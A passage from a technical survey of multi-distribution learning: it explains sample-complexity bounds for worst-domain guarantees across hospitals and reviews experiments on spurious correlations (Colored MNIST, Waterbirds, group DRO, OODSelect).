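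These rates describe how the number of records required grows, but give little indication of its size. With 100 hospitals, $d = 50$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ is 15,000. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' proof, the algorithm would require more than seven trillion records.

### Random choice between rules

The game's output has low error at every hospital only on average over the random choice of rule. Suppose one rule has error 0 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B, and another has the reverse. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an error of 0.25 at both hospitals. But if the network tosses the coin once and installs the chosen rule everywhere, one of the two hospitals will have an error of 0.5, so averaging over rules can hide a bad hospital, as averaging over hospitals can.

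Patients and doctors may also object to a diagnosis that depends on a coin toss. But a developer who insists on a single fixed rule from $H$ may need more examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some classes and some losses, any learner with this restriction needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which again grows with the product of $d$ and $k$. A majority vote of the rules removes the randomness with fewer examples, but the vote is usually not in $H$, and its error can be twice the average error of the rules.

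### Noisy labels and the cost of checking each hospital

The number of examples needed scales as $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ when a perfect rule exists and as $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ in general. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) connects these two rates by showing that about $(d+k)(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough, where $\nu$ is the lowest achievable maximum error across domains.

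They also study learners that see many unlabeled records and choose which ones an expert labels. When $\nu$ is at most a hundredth of $\varepsilon$ and the data are favorable, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. When $\nu$ is larger, their bound has an extra term of $k\nu/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that learners that must output a member of $H$ cannot avoid it. With 100 hospitals, $\nu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this term is 200,000 labels.

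In practice, labels are often somewhat unreliable but not arbitrary. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) assume that the same rule in $H$ is the best possible at every hospital, and that each patient's recorded label contradicts this rule with probability at most some constant below one half. For a single hospital, the number of examples needed still grows like $d/\varepsilon$ despite this noise. The learner can compare two rules on the same patients, and only the patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison.

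With many hospitals, the learner must also find out where a rule is failing. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the ideal rule has a measured error of about 0.25. Telling this apart from $0.25 + \varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The only alternative is to learn a good rule for that hospital from its own data, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples, and compare the two. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the learner needs the smaller of these two amounts of data from every hospital. In their hard case a rule may be failing at just one hospital, and since the learner doesn't know which, it has to test them all.

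The table applies their formulas to $k = 100$ and $d = 50$, without constants and logarithms.

| Allowed excess error $\varepsilon$ | Joint learning, perfect labels | Cost of testing alone, a quarter of labels wrong | Learning each hospital separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, noise removes the whole benefit of learning together. This holds even if every hospital may have its own rule, so requiring a common rule cannot make learning easier. If each hospital's error must also come close to its own lowest possible error, which the learner doesn't know, the learner needs on the order of $k\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ additional examples. This is more than testing requires when $d$ is larger than $1/\varepsilon^2$.

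These data requirements matter most to a developer who wants to be within a percentage point of the best possible error. A developer who needs an error below 0.3 and knows that 0.2 is achievable has a margin of 0.1, and can test each hospital with roughly a hundred records, ignoring constant factors.

### Hospitals that supplied no data

A low maximum error on the listed hospitals also guarantees a low error on any mixture of them, but not on a hospital with other kinds of patients. Deng and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 as one of fairness, using the example of hospital C, which supplied no data. They hoped to carry the benefits of publicly funded research "from preeminent bench to geographically remote bedside". They asked whether a learner could find what later work calls a universal predictor.

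Their method trains two networks against each other. One transforms patients' records, and the other predicts each patient's hospital from the result. The training objective rewards correct diagnoses and penalizes correct predictions of the hospital, to push the learner toward signals that all hospitals share. Their guarantee for unseen hospitals still requires similarity, since it covers only domains within a limited distance of the training domains.

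In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues drop all assumptions about how the new hospital resembles the old ones. The hospitals that supply data are the source domains $D_1, \dots, D_k$, and the new one is the target domain $D'$. An adversary may choose all of these domains. The only assumption is that some rule in $H$ has an error below $\alpha$ at every source, and that rule may do badly at the target.

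Under these conditions no learner can guarantee a low error at the target. In an earlier example, two rules differed only at a rare kind of hospital, where one was always right and the other always wrong. If the target is of that kind and no source is, no amount of source data can show which rule is right. Whatever the learner outputs, its error if the first rule is right and its error if the second is right add up to 1, so at least one of these errors is 0.5 or more. This holds even though, in either case, one of the rules is good at every hospital, including the target.

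### Competing with the worst survivor

Dwork and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the rules that the source data cannot exclude. They choose a limit $\beta$ above $\alpha$ and discard every rule whose error exceeds $\beta$ at any source. The survivors form the benchmark set:

$$H_\beta = \{h \in H : \mathrm{err}_{D_i}(h) \le \beta \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, k\}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's output $\hat h$ must satisfy

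$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(\hat h) \;\le\; \max_{h\in H_\beta} \mathrm{err}_{D'}(h) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every domain } D'.$$

The learner's error at the target must not exceed the worst survivor's by more than a small slack $\varepsilon$. The comparison is with the worst survivor instead of the best because all the survivors did acceptably well at every source, and without assumptions about the target there is no reason to prefer one of them.

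In the earlier example of cutoff rules, suppose $H$ contains only the cutoffs 10, 20, 30 and 40, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If hospital A is the only source, the cutoffs 10 and 20 survive, since both have error 0 there. Their errors at hospital B are 0.18 and 0.36, so the guarantee for B is $0.36 + \varepsilon$. If B also supplies data, only the cutoff 10 survives, and the guarantee for a third hospital with the same kinds of patients as B is $0.18 + \varepsilon$. Adding a hundred hospitals identical to A instead of B would have left that guarantee at $0.36 + \varepsilon$.

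Now suppose half of the patients at the third hospital are healthy with a value of 15, and the rest are easy cases. The cutoff 10 flags all of these healthy patients, so its error is 0.5 and the guarantee is only $0.5 + \varepsilon$. The cutoff 20 would have made no mistakes there, but the data from B eliminated it.

If even one survivor is always wrong at the target, the guarantee allows an error of 1, which rules nothing out. This is more likely when $H$ is large or the sources are all alike, because more rules then survive. The guarantee is useful when the sources were informative enough to remove every rule that would fail at the target. The bound holds for every hospital, but a developer without data from the target doesn't know its value there and so can't tell which case applies.

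### The cost of the strict benchmark

Any survivor meets the guarantee automatically, so a learner only has to find one. With unlimited data from each source this would be trivial, and min-max training would do it. With limited data, Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of labeled examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big).$$

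The fraction is roughly the number of examples needed to tell an error of $\alpha$ from an error of $\beta$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ it is 20. With $k = 100$ sources and $d = 50$, the total is $20 \times 100 \times 50 = 100{,}000$ examples, or 1,000 from each hospital, ignoring constants, logarithms and the confidence term. Narrowing the margin by lowering $\beta$ to 0.11 raises the fraction to 1,100 and the total to 5.5 million.

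The total contains the product $kd$, unlike the sum $k+d$ in multi-distribution learning. The proof explains why. Each patient has a long list of yes-or-no features, and each rule in $H$ predicts the diagnosis from one feature alone. One feature is reliable at every source. Each of the others is a decoy that is unreliable at exactly one source. A miniature version with three sources and seven features looks like this, for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

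| Source | Error using feature 1 | Features 2 and 3 | Features 4 and 5 | Features 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hospital 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The learner doesn't know which feature is which. Only feature 1 has an error of at most 0.2 on every domain, so it is the only survivor. At the target, the diagnosis always equals feature 1 and is independent of the other features. Feature 1 therefore has error 0 there and every other feature has error 0.5, so the learner has to identify feature 1 exactly.

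Data from one hospital can expose only that hospital's decoys, so the learner has to search at every hospital, and adding up these searches gives the factor $k$. Each search requires a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of decoys, and that logarithm is proportional to $d$ because $H$ can contain about $2^d$ rules. The bound still applies if the learner chooses which hospital to sample next based on its results so far. It also applies if the guarantee has to hold only for this one target, where the universal rule is perfect, so the large number of examples doesn't come from having to prepare for every conceivable hospital.

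In the full construction with 100 sources, a decoy has an error of 0.25 at one hospital and 0.10 at the other 99. Its average error is 0.1015, barely above the hidden feature's 0.1000, but it performs at chance level on the target.

Multi-distribution learning would be easy with the same sources. A learner that picked a feature at random for each patient would have an expected error of about 0.1015 at every source, without using any data. But almost all the features it could pick are decoys, so its error at the target would be close to 0.5. A majority vote of the features would fail there too. Mixing rules evens out their failures at the source hospitals, but it doesn't remove rules that will fail together elsewhere.

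Dwork and colleagues describe one exception. Suppose $H$ is closed under majority votes, meaning that the vote of any rules in $H$ is itself a rule in $H$. Cutoff rules have this property, because a vote among cutoffs gives the same answers as their middle one. The learner can then run the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues and take the vote of the resulting rules. If the vote is wrong about a patient, at least half of the rules are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice their average error. If $\beta$ is larger than $2\alpha$, the vote can therefore qualify as a survivor, and the cost falls to about

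$$\frac{d + k + \log(1/\delta)}{(\beta - 2\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, this is 15,000 examples instead of 37,500. In the earlier example, $\beta$ is exactly $2\alpha$, so the shortcut does not apply. Most classes also lack the property. For instance, a vote among weighted sums of several lab values is usually not equivalent to any single weighted sum.

### Letting survivors fail at a few sources

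The cost falls sharply if a rule may exceed the limit $\beta$ at a small share $\gamma$ of the sources and still survive. For $\gamma$ between $1/k$ and $1/4$, Dwork and colleagues prove that this relaxed benchmark requires about

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

examples. The number of sources has disappeared from the formula. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the example with 100 hospitals needs about 10,000 labeled records instead of 100,000. The table uses the same values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $d$ and again leaves out constants, logarithms and the confidence term.

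| Share of sources where a survivor may fail | Examples with 100 sources | Examples with 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict benchmark) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 4,000 |

One of the two algorithms behind this result uses small random batches. The learner picks a source at random, draws a few records from it, and checks whether each rule's error on the batch is above the midpoint between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, here 0.15. It repeats this many times and outputs the rule whose error was above the midpoint on the fewest batches.

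Under the strict benchmark, a rule may have to be rejected because it fails at a single hospital out of 100, and a random draw picks that hospital only 1% of the time. Under the relaxed benchmark with $\gamma = 0.1$, any rule that must be rejected fails at 11 or more hospitals. The batches are large enough that such a rule has a bad batch more than 8% of the time, compared with at most 0.34% for the universal rule. The learner can tell these rates apart without accurately estimating the error at any particular hospital. If there are very many hospitals, it never contacts most of them.

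The other algorithm checks each rule's average error over every possible set of 11 hospitals. There are about 140 trillion such sets among 100 hospitals, so nobody could run it in this form. The theorems count only labeled records, not computing time.

For the lower bound, Dwork and colleagues reuse the hidden-feature construction with fewer distinct hospitals. They copy each of nine hospitals at least 11 times to fill the list of 100. A decoy that fails at one hospital also fails at all its copies, so it fails at least 11 times when only ten failures are allowed. The learner again has to find the hidden feature, but this takes about $1/\gamma$ separate searches instead of $k$.

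### What the relaxation gives up

A learner that meets the relaxed benchmark may output a rule that is always wrong at ten of the 100 hospitals that supplied its data. The guarantee for the target also weakens, because more rules survive and the worst of them may be worse. In the original hidden-feature example, each decoy fails at only one source, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ all the decoys survive and the learner may output any of them. The error bound at the target rises from $\varepsilon$ to $0.5 + \varepsilon$. In this case, the learner needs less data because the guarantee has become nearly useless.

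Dwork and colleagues justify the relaxation on the grounds that a few sources may be anomalous, like the earlier hospital with random labels. But an unusual hospital may also be the one most similar to the target. Suppose that eight of the 100 sources are small rural clinics and the target is a ninth. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the relaxed benchmark allows a rule that is wrong about every patient at all eight clinics, which the strict benchmark would exclude. That rule may well be wrong at the ninth clinic too. A developer who uses the relaxed benchmark to prepare for rural hospitals should therefore check the chosen rule separately at the rural sources.

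### Back to randomly drawn domains

The relaxed benchmark is easier to defend when the sources are a random sample of hospitals, because a rule that fails at few of them probably fails at few others. Dwork and colleagues prove this with the domain shattering dimension, written $d_G$ here to keep it apart from the VC dimension. For an extra margin $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every survivor $h$ satisfies

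$$\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \beta + \eta] \;\le\; \gamma + C\big(\sqrt{\gamma a} + a\big), \qquad a = \frac{d_G \log^2 (2k) + \log(2/\delta)}{k},$$

where $C$ is a constant. As the number of sources grows, $a$ shrinks toward zero and the bound on the bad-domain share approaches $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, more hospitals can never bring it below 10%.

To aim for a bad-domain share of about 1%, a developer has to set $\gamma$ to about 1% as well. In the running example, the formula for labeled data then gives a total of 100,000 records, whether there are 1,000 hospitals or 10,000. With 10,000 hospitals, that is an average of ten records each. In the earlier analysis of min-max training, by contrast, the total grows with the number of hospitals. The network still has to include as many hospitals as $d_G$ requires.

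Even with this theorem, the guarantee for an arbitrary target can be useless. The theorem limits how many hospitals any one survivor fails at, but different survivors can fail at different hospitals. For example, there could be 1,000 equally likely hospitals and 1,000 survivors, each always wrong at a different hospital and always right at the rest. Every survivor then has a bad-domain share of 0.1%. But the worst survivor at each hospital has an error of 1, so comparing with the worst survivor gives no useful guarantee at any hospital. In this example, the developer gets a much better guarantee by assuming that hospitals are random draws than by competing with the worst survivor.

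### A few labeled patients from the target

A rural hospital might be able to label a small number of its own records, and one would expect this to reduce the need for data from elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case it does not. The source data requirement stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of labeled target examples reaches the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

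With that many target records, a learner could find a rule from the target data alone. For $d = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number is about 5,000, ignoring constants and the confidence term. If every survivor has zero error on the target, the number grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead and is about 500.

The proof again uses one relevant feature hidden among many decoys, but this time the target's labels are so noisy that each one gives very little information about which feature matters. Even a sample that rules out most of the candidates doesn't help much. If it cuts their number from $2^{50}$ to $2^{25}$, about 34 million remain, and the learner still needs about half as much source data as before, because the amount needed is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

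This result concerns the hardest cases. If the source data leave only three plausible rules, a modest target sample may be enough to choose between them. Checking a finished rule takes the same amount of data whatever the VC dimension of its class, because the test involves only that rule. By the cautious formula used earlier for test hospitals, 738 labeled patients are enough to measure the rule's error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A rural hospital with that many labeled patients could find out that a rule fails there, even if it had far too few to learn a better one.

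## Controlled experiments on benchmark datasets

Under the theorems, a predictor with low average error can fail completely on some domains, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such predictors. Researchers have tested whether it does on datasets where they control how the domains differ. In most of these experiments, a feature is correlated with the label in most of the training data, the predictor learns to rely on that feature, and the correlation disappears or reverses in some domain.

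If a predictor uses only one such feature, its error on domain $D$ is exactly $p_D$, the share of cases in $D$ where the feature points to the wrong label. With two equally common labels, a feature that carries no information in a new domain is wrong half the time, so the predictor performs at chance. If the feature's link to the label has reversed, the predictor is wrong more than half the time. Total failure requires that the feature point to the wrong label in every case and that the predictor ignore everything else.

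### Colored digits

The best-known demonstration is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Colored MNIST is the original version of the colored-digit task described earlier, and its images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each label indicates whether the digit is below five, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues colored each image red or green to match its recorded label, except for a share $p_D$ of images, which got the other color. This share is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

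| Method | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

A rule that used only color would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain. Pooled training produced a model close to that rule. The model's test error of 83% is far worse than chance, though short of total failure. Reversing all its answers would make it 83% accurate, but a developer would need labeled images from the test domain to know that.

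Pooled training and min-max training both favor the color rule over the shape rule when color misleads 10% of the time in one training domain and 20% in the other, as in the earlier comparison of the two rules.

Invariant risk minimization instead uses the fact that color is not equally reliable in the two domains. Suppose a network has 85% confidence in the label that the color suggests. This is too low for the domain where color is right 90% of the time and too high for the domain where it is right 80% of the time. Shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so a confidence of 75% suits both. The method turns this difference into a penalty. If $L_i(h)$ is the loss of network $h$ in training domain $i$, and the size of the network's output expresses its confidence, the method minimizes

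$$\sum_i \left[L_i(h) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,L_i(w\cdot h)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The squared term is positive whenever multiplying the outputs by some number other than 1 would reduce the loss in that domain, which means the network is too confident or not confident enough there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and when it is large, a network that uses shape can have a lower total loss than one that uses color, even though the shape network has a higher training error.

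Later experiments were less encouraging for invariant risk minimization. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the method's original code on different colored digits, with two colors per label, and found it no better than pooled training, while a network given gray images worked perfectly. If the two labels have no color in common, color predicts the label perfectly in every training domain, so comparing domains can't show that it is unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the method failed most clearly in versions of the task where color was the reliable clue and shape was the misleading one. Colored MNIST is therefore good evidence that pooled training can do far worse than chance in a domain where a feature's relationship to the label reverses, but weaker evidence that knowing the training domains solves the problem.

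### Birds on the wrong background

In Colored MNIST, the training data contain no domain where color usually predicts the wrong label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied training data that include only a few difficult cases. They made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Each combination of bird type and background is a group, and the groups serve as the domains.

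| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

A rule that used only the background would misclassify 240 of the 4,795 images. Its average error would be 5%, but it would misclassify every image in two of the four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues compared pooled training with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which is min-max training for neural networks. Like the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues for a fixed list of hospitals, group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. It takes less than 5% longer than pooled training. They also varied the regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One kind was a penalty on large network weights, made 10,000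 times as strong as usual. Another was early stopping, after one pass through the data instead of 300. To compute average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

| Regularization | Average, pooled | Worst group, pooled | Average, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
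| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard regularization, both methods label every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The worst-domain training error is zero, so group DRO has nothing to improve. But a large network can memorize 56 images without learning what waterbirds on land have in common. The theorem on min-max training avoids this problem by assuming there are enough examples to measure every rule's error accurately in each domain.

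Strong regularization keeps the network from memorizing every training image, so it must make some errors. Pooled training concentrates them in the rare groups, where they add least to the average error. With the strong penalty, pooled training classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly, even on the training images. This matches 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO classified at least 97.5% of every group correctly in training, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images.

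In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO under standard settings raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but gave no improvement on the other two datasets. Their conclusion that group DRO gives no improvement without strong regularization therefore holds only for those two.

Because small groups are easier to memorize, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the measured loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training images, before looking for the largest. With $C = 2$, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

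After tuning both methods, they reported an average accuracy of 97.0% for pooled training and 93.5% for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for pooled training and 91.4% for group DRO. On 10,000 images in the training proportions, group DRO would make 350 more mistakes in total than pooled training, but roughly 30 fewer on the about 117 images that show waterbirds on land.

A simpler method samples every group equally often in training, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%. But it still minimizes an average, with every group weighted equally. On a language task, it did slightly worse on the worst group than pooled training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

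Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but the labels don't have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the rare group is blond men. They replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% with pooled training.

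### How severe the failures were

Failures under pooled training varied widely in severity across these experiments. The language task in the table is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In its training data, sentence pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions.

| Experiment | Average accuracy | Error in the worst domain | Severity |
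|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 0.93 | near-total failure |
| Colored MNIST | 87.4% (training domains) | 0.83 | far worse than chance |
| Celebrity photographs, standard | 94.8% | 0.59 | slightly worse than chance |
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 0.40 | slightly better than chance |
| Language task, standard | 82.5% | 0.34 | decline (guessing gives 0.67) |

Comparing these errors with chance requires care, because each group in the Waterbirds data contains only one kind of bird. A network that called every bird a landbird would label two groups entirely correctly and the other two entirely incorrectly, without using the background. Very high error in a group could therefore just mean that the network rarely predicts the less common label.

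This can't be the whole explanation for the early-stopped network. Its average error was 6.2%, and waterbirds on water make up 22% of the weighted test data, so it mislabeled at most 28% of them. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, as seems very likely, the network recognized most waterbirds on water and almost none on land.

The near-total failure also came from a deliberately restricted network. The same kind of network with standard settings had an error of 0.40 on its worst group, so the Waterbirds results don't show that pooled training normally produces total failure.

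### Finding the rare groups without labels

Developers often don't know which images belong to a rare group. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) suggests using the same memorization that made group DRO ineffective under standard settings to find them. A fully trained network labels nearly all its training images correctly, but it can label typical images with a shared rule and may have to memorize the exceptions. The predicted labels of memorized images should change more easily when the images are altered, so Kumar blurs each training image and flags those whose predicted label changes.

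On Waterbirds, blurring changed the label for about 70% of images in each of the two rare groups, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the common groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from rare groups.

Kumar then split the images of each kind of bird into flagged and unflagged sets, and retrained the network, sampling all four sets equally often. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, so this increased the share of waterbirds on land in the training sample from 1% to about 13%. Sampling the true groups equally would increase it to 25%.

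| Accuracy | Pooled training | Flagged images | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| All test images | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Average in the training proportions | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

Without group labels, accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when labels were used. This is most of the gain achieved with labels, but it comes from a single run on one dataset. Kumar did not vary the amount of blur or compare the method with earlier ones under the same conditions.

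The three methods rank in opposite orders in the last two rows of the table. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the groups that are rare in training make up half of the images. The last row gives the average of the same four group accuracies with the weights that Sagawa and colleagues used. So whether rebalancing raises or lowers average accuracy depends entirely on how common the difficult images are.

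### Choosing a model with few examples of the rare groups

The Waterbirds validation set, used to compare settings and decide when to stop training, was also balanced. The paper that introduced Waterbirds warns that tuning for the worst group would be harder with a validation set as skewed as the training data. Such a set would contain about 1,200 images, only 14 of them waterbirds on land, so a single image would change the measured accuracy on that group by seven points. If two models had true accuracies of 80% and 90% on this group and their mistakes were independent, the worse model would score higher 15% of the time, and the two would tie 16% of the time.

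Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this more realistic case. They compared five ways of correcting a network that relies on a misleading feature. Their training and validation sets were both small, and the feature was very strongly linked to the label in each. They found that the validation sets had too few examples of the rare groups for reliable model selection.

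Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and another method that relies on group labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It changes images just enough to change the network's answer, then uses them as extra training data to remove the misleading link. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the misleading feature, rather than using it from the start, so their comparison doesn't contradict group DRO's earlier success.

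For the methods that need group labels, they also tried groups from an automated tool, which sorts images by the regions that most influenced the network. The tool had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

### Better models that do worse on part of the new data

Researchers built misleading features into Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. On many benchmarks with more natural differences between domains, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on data from a new domain too, and some researchers have concluded from this that misleading features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern in accuracy often comes from averaging over very different examples.

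Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on familiar data, and we test both on 100 images from a new hospital. On 75 of the images, A gets 50 right and B gets 54. On the other 25, A gets 24 right and B gets 10. A gets more right overall, 74 to 64, although it does worse on three quarters of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues search for such subsets with a method called OODSelect ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"):

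1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with many different architectures and settings, all on the same training domains.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on new examples from the training domains.
3. Record which models are right about each example from the new domain.
4. Choose a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy on familiar data.

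There are far too many possible subsets to check them all. The method therefore gives each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{familiar accuracy},\ \text{subset accuracy}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $S$ is the desired size of the subset. They use 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to select the best settings, and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

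The table lists the largest reported subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Data from the new domain | Size of the subset | Share | Correlation on all the data | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
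| Online comments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on about three quarters of the chest X-rays, but on only about 6% of the sketches in PACS.

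Salaudeen and colleagues report that rank correlation leads to the same conclusions, but the correlation is positive for two datasets at the sizes in the table. On the PACS sketches, it is clearly negative only for a subset of 20 images. For the tissue slides from hospital 5, it reaches −0.71 on a subset of 15,000, about 10% of the data. The chest X-ray and online comment results don't have this problem.

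These subsets are not natural domains. No hospital treats exactly these 55,000 patients, and the researchers chose the X-rays because of how the models performed on them. With thousands of examples to choose from, a search will find some on which stronger models happened to do worse. Their controls address several versions of this objection:

- The correlations in the table come from models that played no part in choosing the examples, so the subsets don't just reflect accidental mistakes by particular models.
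- Random subsets of the same size usually have a strong positive correlation.
- The examples that the most models get wrong mostly show little correlation, so general difficulty does not explain the result.
- For chest X-rays, the negative correlation becomes weaker but remains when the models used for choosing and for testing have entirely different architectures.
- Images that differ most from the training images, according to a separate image model, don't produce the same negative correlations.

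The subsets found at different sizes also overlap more than random ones would. In the chest X-rays, one subset had a higher share of patients with a certain category of lung-lining conditions (68% versus 61% overall), but almost the same share of X-rays with no finding.

The controls make it unlikely that the subsets are accidents of the search, but they don't identify the cause. Stronger models may rely more on a feature that is misleading for these examples, as Salaudeen and colleagues believe. Differences in labeling are another possible cause. The X-ray collections used different annotation guidelines, so a model that had learned one set well could lose accuracy wherever another set disagreed. The test on difficult examples doesn't rule this out, because it mainly addresses random labeling errors.

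The paper also discusses the view that a feature is not really misleading if it improves average accuracy in the new domain. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about the average, but it is little help to patients in the subset where the feature does harm.

OODSelect shows that stronger models do worse than weaker ones on the selected subsets, but not that they fail completely. The correlation would be negative even if stronger models were 80% accurate on a subset and weaker ones 85%. Some models were near or below chance on the selected wildlife images, while all were above chance on the selected tissue slides.

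In most of these datasets, the new data come from a single source, so the average error is an average over one domain. A model can have a low average error at every hospital and still have a high error for some patients at each. A guarantee on worst-domain error covers those patients only if they count as a separate domain.

### Estimating the worst domain from a few

A benchmark usually has only a few domains, so the worst one it contains may be much easier than the worst one a model will meet. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose adding a correction for this. For each of $N$ domains, they train a model on all the others and measure its error on the one left out. If $M$ is the largest of these errors and $m$ the smallest, their score is

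$$M + \frac{M-m}{N-2}.$$

To justify it, they treat the errors as coming from one fixed model whose true errors over all domains range from $a$ to $b$. They assume that $M$ is at most $(b-a)/N$ below $b$, and that $m$ is at most $(b-a)/N$ above $a$. The observed gap $M-m$ is then at least $(N-2)/N$ times the true gap $b-a$, so

$$b \le M + \frac{b-a}{N} \le M + \frac{M-m}{N-2}.$$

This assumption often fails. If errors are spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, $M$ falls too far below $b$ about a third of the time. The score also doesn't reflect rare kinds of domain that are missing from the sample. For example, a tool that fails totally at a few hospitals and is perfect elsewhere scores zero whenever the sample includes none of those hospitals.

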